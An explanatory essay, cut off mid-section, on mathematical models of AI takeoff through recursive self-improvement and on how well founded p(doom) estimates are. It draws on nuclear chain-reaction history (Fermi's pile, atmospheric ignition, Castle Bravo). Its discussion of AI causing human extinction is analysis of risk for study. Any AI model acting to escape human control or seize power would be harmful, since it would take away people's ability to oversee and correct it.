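# Quantitative models of AI takeoff and the credibility of probability-of-doom estimates

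## What a takeoff model and a probability of doom each claim

In writing on AI safety, *takeoff* means the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual explanation of how this would happen is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. A takeoff model is an attempt to estimate, usually with equations or a simulation, how fast this would happen and under what conditions. A *probability of doom*, or p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or some comparably permanent catastrophe. The two are often discussed together, but a takeoff model does not by itself imply a particular p(doom).

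Physicists can use the measured properties of uranium to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself, then test the calculation by experiment. If researchers can derive and test a forecast of runaway AI progress in the same way, the probabilities of catastrophe that people quote might deserve some of the same confidence. If they cannot, it is unclear what those probabilities are based on. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked the people who warn of catastrophe to produce a formal model.

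### Good's argument and its gap

The idea of a runaway goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

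"Unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine can design a better machine, there is a next step, but it might be smaller or harder than the last. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the reasoning premise by premise and identified an assumption that Good had left unstated. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It might fail, he wrote, if beyond some point a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, although every machine would design a better one. Good's stated premises are consistent with both this outcome and a constant gain of 10% per generation, which would increase intelligence more than a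 hundredfold in forty-nine generations.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the proportionality thesis fairly plausible because modest differences in design ability among people seem to produce enormous differences in what they design. He compared Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing comparable. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on intuition about one famous case.

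He also pointed out that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, which makes it difficult to attach numbers to it. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as the logarithm of the first. For example, a steady 10% gain per generation is compound growth on the original scale, but on the logarithmic scale it becomes a series of equal steps, each a smaller percentage of the total than the one before. Anyone who claims that intelligence will explode therefore needs to explain what the units are.

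The argument also has no timeline. In Chalmers's reconstruction, its conclusion is only that vastly more capable systems will arrive at some point if nothing prevents it. To conclude that they will arrive "soon after", he has to add the premise that they will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The argument omits how much each improvement adds to the next and how long each one takes, so a takeoff model has to supply both.

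### Speed is one question, harm another

Even a correct model of this kind would predict only the speed of takeoff, not its outcome. Good treated the two separately from the beginning. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In his famous 1965 paper, he estimated that the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine would be immense, "although the sign is uncertain". He opened the same paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

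Growth equations contain no term for what AI systems would want, so inferring harm from the speed of a takeoff requires further premises about their values. Chalmers declined to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, but he thought the values of superintelligent machines might largely determine what happens in a world that has them.

Getting from a takeoff model to a probability of doom also requires premises about what the systems could do. Chalmers noted that an explosion in programming ability need not bring the ability to wage war or make peace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds this doubt into an economic model. It separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy, and allows the narrow ones to accelerate alone. The philosopher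 Toby Ord raises a related problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Several recent models track how efficiently AI uses its computing power, and Ord observes that runaway growth in that efficiency would produce much more AI labour from the same chips without making each AI worker any cleverer. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer. The extra labour alone could be dangerous, but showing that it would be requires a separate argument.

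The outcome also depends on how people respond. Chalmers expected that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people, or the machines themselves, lost the wish to build more capable successors or actively prevented others from building them. Ord lists measures that governments or companies could take, including monthly limits on capability increases and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels.

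Speed does bear on harm. Ord sets risk aside for the purposes of his mathematics, but he first explains why a fast takeoff would worry him: capabilities might outrun safety research, society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and a lead of a few months over a rival could become decisive. Speed is then one input to the probability of doom. The relation is easy to write down, with the vertical bar read as "given":

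P(doom) = P(takeoff) × P(doom | takeoff) + P(no takeoff) × P(doom | no takeoff)

If a perfect model showed that a takeoff will happen, P(takeoff) would be one and the second product, which covers catastrophe without a takeoff, would be zero. Two people who accepted every equation in the model could still disagree about how likely a takeoff is to end in catastrophe. If, to use invented figures, one put that chance at 2% and the other at 60%, those would be their values of p(doom), which differ by a factor of thirty. AI could also in principle cause a catastrophe without a takeoff, so a person who rejects the whole idea of an intelligence explosion can still have a p(doom) above zero.

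### Where the numbers come from

Real estimates differ by more than that. In April 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. A year later, the Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud gave a p(doom) of 85% in an interview. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". CNBC reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

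Some of these people were answering different questions. Things could go really, really badly without extinction, and only Hubinger's figure has a deadline. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. A forecasting tournament in late 2022 asked everyone the same question, and the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median expert forecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite those results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, as part of a wider complaint that a probability has no authority of its own and a sceptic is entitled to ask how the forecaster got it.

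The most familiar kind of probability is an observed frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting the accidents of similar drivers in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. A probability can also follow from a tested theory. If two healthy parents each carry one copy of the gene variant that causes a recessive disease, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting both copies. A doctor can work this out from the rules of inheritance, without statistics about that family. When neither data nor theory can provide a number, people have to rely on personal judgement, as when a racegoer looks over the horses and gives one of them a one in five chance of winning. Philosophers call this a *subjective probability*, meaning a number that expresses a degree of belief.

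The better-founded methods can be extended to some events nobody has observed, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between size and frequency, while physics helps them estimate how much energy a global catastrophe would take. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works only because the system is purely physical, and that AI catastrophe has neither a comparable class of past events nor a theory to deduce from. Estimates of it are therefore subjective probabilities, or, in their phrase, "feelings dressed up as numbers".

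The phrase is a little unfair, because a judgement can draw on partial data and partial theory. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this when they say that forecasters often cannot spell out the reasoning behind an intuition. A good takeoff model would be a partial theory that could constrain one factor in the formula above. The other factors would still rest on judgement, and the resulting p(doom) would be only as well founded as its weakest factor.

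### Conditions, dates and what would count against them

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. The chain-reaction calculation is directly falsifiable, because the pile of uranium either sustains a reaction or doesn't. Some kinds of AI forecasts are easier to falsify than others.

Some predict a date. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he labelled this, with his other conclusions, as mainly his own opinion. Chalmers collected later examples: the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in 1993, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030; Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021; the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in 2005, predicted human-level AI by 2030. Good's date and Yudkowsky's have passed without the event. (Yudkowsky had disowned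 his long before it fell due.)

A dated forecast is easy to check, but a miss is evidence against the assumptions behind the date taken together and doesn't show which one is wrong. Yudkowsky had extrapolated trends in computer hardware, and perhaps hardware was the wrong thing to extrapolate. Good's date was also wrong, but that doesn't refute his reasoning about machines that design machines. This is little support for the reasoning, because it doesn't specify timing and is therefore compatible with any date.

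Other forecasts state a condition. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the pace of algorithmic improvement changes when the level already reached rises by 1%, while human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This ratio of percentage changes, which economists call an elasticity, measures the strength of the feedback. If the pace rises by more than 1%, progress keeps speeding up by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress continues at a constant exponential rate. If it rises by less, the growth rate falls over time. The condition doesn't establish when the feedback will cross the 1% threshold, or whether it ever will.

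The "if" statement is mathematical, so no experiment could refute it. Observation can refute the claim that these equations describe AI research, and any particular value reported for the feedback. If researchers measured a value well above one and progress slowed while outside inputs stayed fixed, either the measurement or the model would be wrong. This is hard to test in practice because AI companies keep buying more computing power, so faster progress may reflect more spending. The strength of the feedback can also change as bottlenecks appear, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, so a condition that holds this year may not hold next year.

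Some takeoff models have capability reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen, but he would still count such a model as successful if it fitted a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives, such as ordinary exponential growth, and explained why progress was so fast. Data could settle that comparison before the predicted date of the singularity.

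A probability of doom is harder to prove wrong than either kind of forecast. If someone puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, both survival and extinction are compatible with that estimate. A weather forecast for a single day has the same problem, but weather forecasters make many forecasts that can be checked together. Over a thousand days on which they give a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about a hundred. Human extinction allows only one trial, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the estimate.

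None of this was urgent when Good imagined a machine that helped to design its successor, because the feedback loop was still hypothetical. By 2026, as Ord records, AI systems help to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve existing ones, and leading companies speak increasingly of handing over the work of building the next model. The condition can now be applied to what these companies report. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from the data available in September 2026. They found that the feedback was below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger.

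## How the nuclear chain reaction was calculated and tested

The nuclear chain reaction also began as a conditional prediction with no date. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched out a chain reaction, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Szilard needed an element that would release more neutrons than it absorbed. He first thought, mistakenly, of beryllium, according to *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008). For about five years his reasoning was sound, but no one knew of a material it applied to. In late 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after a neutron hits it. Physicists soon found that each split releases two or three more neutrons.

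### The multiplication factor

The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.99, a thousand fissions lead to 990 in the next generation, and after a thousand generations the reaction has almost certainly died out. If k is 1.01, a thousand fissions grow to about 21 million per generation after the same number of generations.

If each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next generation, the number of neutrons after n generations is kⁿ times the starting number. Over many generations, that number shrinks toward zero if k is even slightly below one and grows without limit if k is slightly above one, although the behavior of any single neutron barely differs between the two cases.

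Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Below the threshold, these neutrons sustain a steady neutron level proportional to 1/(1 − k). The level is ten times as high at k = 0.9 as at k = 0, a hundred times as high at 0.99 and a thousand times as high at 0.999. An experimenter who raises k slowly can therefore use the neutron level to tell when the threshold is near.

A neutron may be captured or escape before it causes a fission. Capture depends on the materials. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that fissions readily, and the rest tends to capture fast neutrons. But slow neutrons are much more likely to make the rare isotope fission, so natural uranium can sustain a reaction if something slows the neutrons first. Graphite does this without capturing too many. Escape depends mainly on size, because neutrons leave through the surface while fissions happen throughout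 the volume, so a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons.

Physicists therefore use two versions of k. One describes an infinitely large arrangement of given materials, from which no neutrons can escape. The other, the effective k, describes a real pile. If the infinite version is below one, no pile of those materials can sustain a chain reaction, however large. If it is above one, a large enough pile can, and physicists have to find the size required.

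### Measuring k in piles too small to run

Enrico Fermi, who led the American work, needed to find the infinite k without building anything enormous, so he invented what he called the exponential experiment. His group stacked graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a regular lattice to make a column about 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high. They put a neutron source near the bottom and indium foils at several heights. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the foils' radioactivity showed how quickly the neutron density fell towards the top.

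The density falls exponentially in any such column because neutrons leak out of the sides, and the width determines how fast it would fall from leakage alone. If it falls more slowly than that, the uranium must be adding more neutrons than the materials absorb. In the approximation that Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, used for k close to one,

k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

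Here a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the density falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L is a measure of how far a neutron travels between its release and its capture. In the eighteenth column, a was 256.9 cm and L² was 712 cm². Leakage alone would have made b about 57.8 cm. The group measured 62.7 cm, about five centimetres more, which gives k = 1.032. The column was too small to sustain a chain reaction, but this result was evidence that a large enough pile would.

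The early results were discouraging. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, traces the series from the spring of 1942, when the first column gave a k of about 0.87. The iron cans around the uranium oxide and the impurities inside it each seemed to cost a few per cent. Fermi's group replaced the cans with pressed lumps of oxide, heated them to drive out moisture, and reached 0.918. Very pure oxide took k past one that summer, better graphite brought it to 1.039, and a lattice of uranium metal gave 1.07. (Reed has about 1.09 for the metal, but Fermi's own report works through the measurement and arrives at 1.07.)

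### Chicago Pile-1

On 16 November 1942 the group began to build a full-sized pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They had enough uranium metal only for the centre, so most of the lattice used uranium oxide. They designed the pile to be larger than the predicted critical size because that prediction relied on measurements from much smaller columns and on an average over several lattices of different quality.

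Fermi also took measurements as the pile was being built. Every night his group irradiated an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured the foil's radioactivity. Even if k for the lattice were exactly one, this activity would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, so Fermi divided the squared radius by the activity. The ratio would stay constant if k were exactly one, but it would fall if the pile was approaching the threshold, reaching zero at the layer where the reaction became self-sustaining.

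Some of Fermi's readings follow. The last column extends a straight line through each ratio and the one above it, down to zero.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Squared radius ÷ activity | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

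The simple straight-line forecast of the critical point starts seven layers too low and improves as the pile grows. Its errors are on the safe side, since anyone who used it would have expected the pile to become critical too early. Fermi drew a curve through the readings and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. His group stopped at the 57th, during the night of 1 December.

The next afternoon, one last strip of neutron-absorbing cadmium was still partly in the pile. Fermi told Arthur Compton, the head of the laboratory, that pulling it out another twelve inches would make the reaction self-sustaining, and it did, according to the Nuclear Museum. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. With all the cadmium out, its effective k was about 1.0006.

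The calculation from the small columns was slightly wrong. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account published in 1945, says that the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi worked backwards from the actual size and concluded that the columns had understated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is small for a quantity near 1.05, but it is five or six times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold. The columns were good enough to show that a pile would work and roughly how big it had to be, but it took the nightly foil measurements to identify the layer at which the pile would become critical.

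### Why the reaction grew slowly

An effective k of 1.0006 means the number of fissions grows by 0.06% in each generation. Doubling then takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,156 generations. The doubling time in seconds depends on the *generation time*, which is the time from one fission to the next.

Most neutrons are prompt, meaning that the nucleus releases them at the moment it splits. Slow neutrons survive in graphite for something like a thousandth of a second, so a fair estimate is that the Chicago pile's power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*, a page of reactor-training material, gives a shorter prompt generation time of about 0.00005 seconds, which suits reactors that use ordinary water. With that figure, the pile's power would have doubled every 0.06 seconds. The difference matters little in practice, because even at the slower rate the power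 would double more than fifty times in one minute, growing by a factor of over a quadrillion, if nothing intervened.

Fermi observed one doubling in about a minute. (His other figure, about two minutes, is the relaxation time, over which the intensity grows by a factor of 2.7.) The pile was slow because fragments of the split nuclei emit some neutrons seconds or even minutes after the split. These delayed neutrons make up about 0.7% of the total, according to training material from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. If their average generation time is 12.5 seconds, the average over all neutrons rises from a thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth. The 1,156 generations then take about 100 seconds. The averaging is crude, but the answer has the right order of magnitude.

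The Chicago physicists knew about this before they built the pile. In a May 1942 report, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described how they had bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from the university's cyclotron, switched the machine off, and filmed the dials of a neutron counter as the late neutrons came in. They found that 1.0 ± 0.2% of fission neutrons arrive at least a hundredth of a second late, a result that the United States Government's account reproduces.

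Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it can't sustain itself without them. If k exceeds one by more than their share of the neutrons, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. At k = 1.01, with 0.7% of neutrons delayed and a prompt generation time of a thousandth of a second, the power would double about every quarter of a second. So raising k by less than 1% would have made the Chicago pile's power grow a few hundred times faster. The speed also depends on the generation time, so the same k can produce a slow reaction or a fast one. The same would be true in AI research of whatever corresponds to k and the generation time.

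Reed found that none of the German wartime piles had any control mechanism, because Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, expected a hot pile to stabilise itself at about 800°C. His argument was wrong, but no German pile ever reached the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, so no experiment exposed the mistake.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The bomb raised another chain-reaction question, which nobody could test gradually. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released might heat the next region of air, and so on around the planet. The forum post *Where's the foom?* quotes a description of this scenario as apparently the first catastrophe mechanism anyone seriously considered.

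The best-known calculation is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so no one relied on it when deciding to go ahead. Physicists had made estimates during the war, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had judged ignition impossible.

The three authors compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen nuclei would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate it away as they flew past nuclei. For the reaction to spread, the first rate had to exceed the second at some temperature. The theory of the radiation was well established, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures. The authors therefore assumed much more fusion than they thought realistic, so that any error would overstate the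 danger.

Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, was lowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6. The heated air would therefore return at most about 60% of the energy it lost, which is like a k of about 0.6 in the previous sections. They added that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and that electrons would increase the losses further by passing energy to light.

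A factor of 1.6 isn't very large, and the paper called its decrease with rising temperature "disquieting". The paper concluded that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### "Three in a million"

LA-602 contains no probability. The figure people usually attach to this episode, three in a million, comes from a March 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton. In her telling, Compton decided during the war to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

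There are good reasons to doubt this story. Buck's account is secondhand, based on a conversation about events some seventeen years earlier. Compton's 1956 memoir describes his alarm when J. Robert Oppenheimer brought him the problem, and his insistence on a firm answer before anyone built a bomb, but it gives no odds. In the story, three in a million is also both the limit on acceptable risk and very nearly the result of the calculation, which would be quite a coincidence. Finally, comparing energy gain with energy loss gives a ratio that shows whether the fire can spread, rather than a probability.

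Bethe made this last objection. After an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* repeated the figure in 1975, he replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. He was better placed to know than Buck, although "impossible" is stronger than the closing words of LA-602. The physicists could still have doubted their calculation. Compton may have meant a subjective probability that it was wrong, but then the number would have been a judgement about the physicists' reliability rather than something they had calculated.

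### When the calculation itself is wrong

A test of a bomb from the same laboratory soon gave good reason to worry about this. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which they had treated as inert, but fast neutrons split it and produce tritium, which fuses readily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

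The predicted yield was wrong by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602. The two numbers are not quite comparable, since the bomb designers were making a best estimate and LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger. But the designers had left out a reaction, rather than getting a number slightly wrong, and a safety factor may not cover that kind of mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a general argument about very small risks. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

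P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the calculated risk is tiny, the second part makes up almost all of the total. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists never published odds for this, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. In an invented example, if there is one chance in ten thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a million that the collider is deadly if the argument is flawed, the total is one in ten billion. This is still small, but it is about 10³⁰ times the calculated figure.

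Ord and colleagues show that a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ cannot be the real risk from the collider, because nobody is that sure an argument is sound. This does not show that the collider was dangerous, since most bad arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway. The risk depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and somebody has to judge that chance because no calculation supplies it.

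A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can help. The collider reviews based one on cosmic rays, which have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with more energy than the collisions in any accelerator. A 1999 review for an American collider relied partly on the survival of the Moon. In 2008, reviewers at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

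The loophole was that anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while a black hole from a collider could be slow enough to stay. Mangano and Steven Giddings therefore examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and have lasted for ages. Their survival is also better evidence than the Earth's, because we would not exist to observe the Earth's destruction. The argument isn't wholly independent, because it needs some physics to connect the stars to the collider, but it doesn't depend on a theory of exactly how such black holes form or decay.

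### What made the claims testable

Chicago Pile-1 had the strongest support of these cases, partly because its builders could measure the quantities that determined k one at a time. They tested each batch of graphite in a column without uranium to find how many neutrons it absorbed. Fermi also devised "danger coefficients" for how much each element, as an impurity, would reduce k. A mistake in one quantity was serious, but other people could find it. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how far slow neutrons diffuse through graphite and got about 35 cm instead of about 50, perhaps because his sample was impure. The German programme gave up graphite and came to depend on heavy water from Norway. Both sides used the same theory, and a purer sample would have corrected the error. The designers of Castle Bravo could likewise have discovered their error about lithium-7 by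 testing it in a laboratory with fast enough neutrons.

The pile's builders could also test the whole system while it was still safe. In a recollection that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Fermi mentioned thirty piles below the critical size and said that, as the last one grew, measurements taken several times a day came out slightly better than calculated. There was no such series of tests for the atmosphere. The Trinity test in July 1945 was the first time a nuclear bomb heated any air, and if it had ignited the atmosphere, there could have been no further tests. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore had to use a deliberately pessimistic assumption in place of measurements.

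Finally, the theory had to hold at different scales. The equations that Fermi applied to a column 2.5 metres wide also gave k to within 0.4% for a pile nearly eight metres across. They still worked in much more powerful reactors, but the list of neutron absorbers turned out to be incomplete. In September 1944 the first plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, designed to run at 250 megawatts, started up and then shut itself down. The cause was xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly and had never built up enough to matter at lower power. Fermi and John Wheeler each worked this out, as Esposito and Pisanti record. The engineers added more fuel, and the reactor reached full power the following February.

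## Growth equations for AI that improves AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, think AI progress could behave like a nuclear pile. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that a little more uranium can take k past one and set off a runaway reaction, with no change in the underlying physics. They call this a threshold effect, and they think AI will probably cross one. (They add that their prediction of extinction doesn't depend on this, because it makes little difference to their argument whether AI surpasses us quickly or slowly.)

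Part of their evidence is the human brain. In gross anatomy, it differs from a chimpanzee's mainly in being three or four times larger, and it grew gradually, yet only humans have been to the moon. They write that an AI model three or four times larger than today's might make a similar leap, or that the leap might take a new architecture and another decade of work. Their own notes contain evidence against relying on size. OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That is five successive quadruplings, and although the models became far more useful, their progress was nowhere near five leaps from ape to human.

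Their other reason is the feedback loop in which AIs build smarter AIs, since feedback is a common cause of thresholds. The feedback loop is easier to put into an equation than the comparison of brains, because it raises a definite question, which is how strong the feedback has to be.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking capacity a mind gains by using its present capacity to improve itself. He discussed evidence from human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs, and proposed that people on each side of the debate write down their return curves and check them against history. He posed this as an open problem and did not choose a curve himself.

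The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates it,

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom assumed that the system contributes some of the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, a system twice as intelligent improves about twice as fast, and its intelligence grows exponentially.

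Benthall replied that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, because a system would probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out, and intelligence grows linearly, by about the same amount each year, instead of exploding.

Both results follow from their assumptions, and a more general model shows how they are related. Let optimisation power be proportional to I^a and recalcitrance to I^b, where I is intelligence. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I^(a−b). Bostrom's case has a = 1 and b = 0, and Benthall's has a = b = 1. The percentage growth rate rises only if a − b is greater than one, so even Bostrom's case, which Benthall counts as an explosion, is on the boundary, with a constant percentage growth rate. If optimisation power is proportional to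 intelligence (a = 1), the percentage growth rate falls whenever recalcitrance rises with intelligence (b > 0).

Benthall used the example of prediction to argue that recalcitrance rises. A program's predictions depend on its data, its prior assumptions, and the accuracy and speed of its calculations. The program can't calculate more accurately than perfectly or faster than its hardware allows, so rewriting its own code can improve its predictions only up to a limit. But the argument doesn't show that this limit is near human ability. In chess, for example, perfect play is well above the level of the best human players. Benthall didn't think his argument was decisive, and neither he nor Bostrom had a unit of intelligence for measuring a and b.

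### Deriving the threshold

Economists already had an equation of this kind with more measurable variables. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy, and several recent models of AI takeoff start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In those models, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, here how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is the rate at which A improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

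The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating work and having to coordinate, so twice as many people achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace of research.

The exponent β is positive and represents ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

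growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples, so progress keeps slowing in percentage terms. According to Jones, the real economy had avoided this slowdown because better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI provides another source of researchers. Once it can do all the research, the amount of research labour is the computing power available to run it, C, multiplied by how much work each unit of computing power does, A. Substituting L = CA gives

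dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ C^λ is just a constant, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Cunningham and colleagues use this elasticity, r, to measure the strength of the feedback. A 1% rise in A provides 1% more AI labour, which raises the growth rate by λ%, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. So r is above one, and progress speeds up by itself, only if λ is larger than β. If β is larger, the growth rate falls, although A still rises.

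Suppose A starts growing at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in a year if the rate held steady. The table shows what happens next for three values of r.

| r | Growth rate after a 100-fold rise in A, relative to the start | Years for the first 100-fold rise | Years for the next 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 19.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

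The growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), so the values in the second column are 100 to the power of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. With r = 1.2, each hundredfold rise takes 40% as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity in the equation after five years.

### How sharp the threshold is

The comparison with fission is looser than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. The chain reaction in a pile slightly below its threshold dies out, whereas AI research with r slightly below one keeps advancing indefinitely. If the pile is slightly above its threshold, the reaction grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, which corresponds to r = 1 and not to growth with ever-shorter doubling times.

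Crossing r = 1 also makes little difference at first. After a hundredfold rise in A, the growth rate is about 5% below its starting value if r is 0.99 and about 5% above it if r is 1.01, so an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

A threshold is more plausible while AI is taking over the research. The substitution L = CA assumes that AI already does all of it. If human and AI researchers are interchangeable and AI does a share s of the work, a 1% rise in A adds only s% to the labour, and r becomes 1 + sλ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 0.6 when humans do all the work, 1 when AI does two thirds of it, and 1.2 when AI does all of it. AI's share could rise quickly, since a hundredfold increase in AI labour with a fixed human staff would take it from 10% to about 92%. That would raise r to about 1.15 fairly soon, without any sudden change in the AI itself.

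Ord cites human population growth as a precedent for this kind of feedback loop. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the human population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In his model, more people produced more technology, which supported more people. In the second half of the twentieth century, population growth slowed because families had fewer children, even though technology kept improving. An equation of this kind can fit a very long record and still fail when one step in the loop stops working.

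The sharp dividing line also depends partly on the choice of equation. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that under dA/dt = A log A, growth outpaces every exponential but A never becomes infinite. Research might grow this way if, for example, each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He acknowledges that only a narrow range of equations behave like this, but he finds such growth much more common in models with a delay between improvements.

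### A second quantity called r

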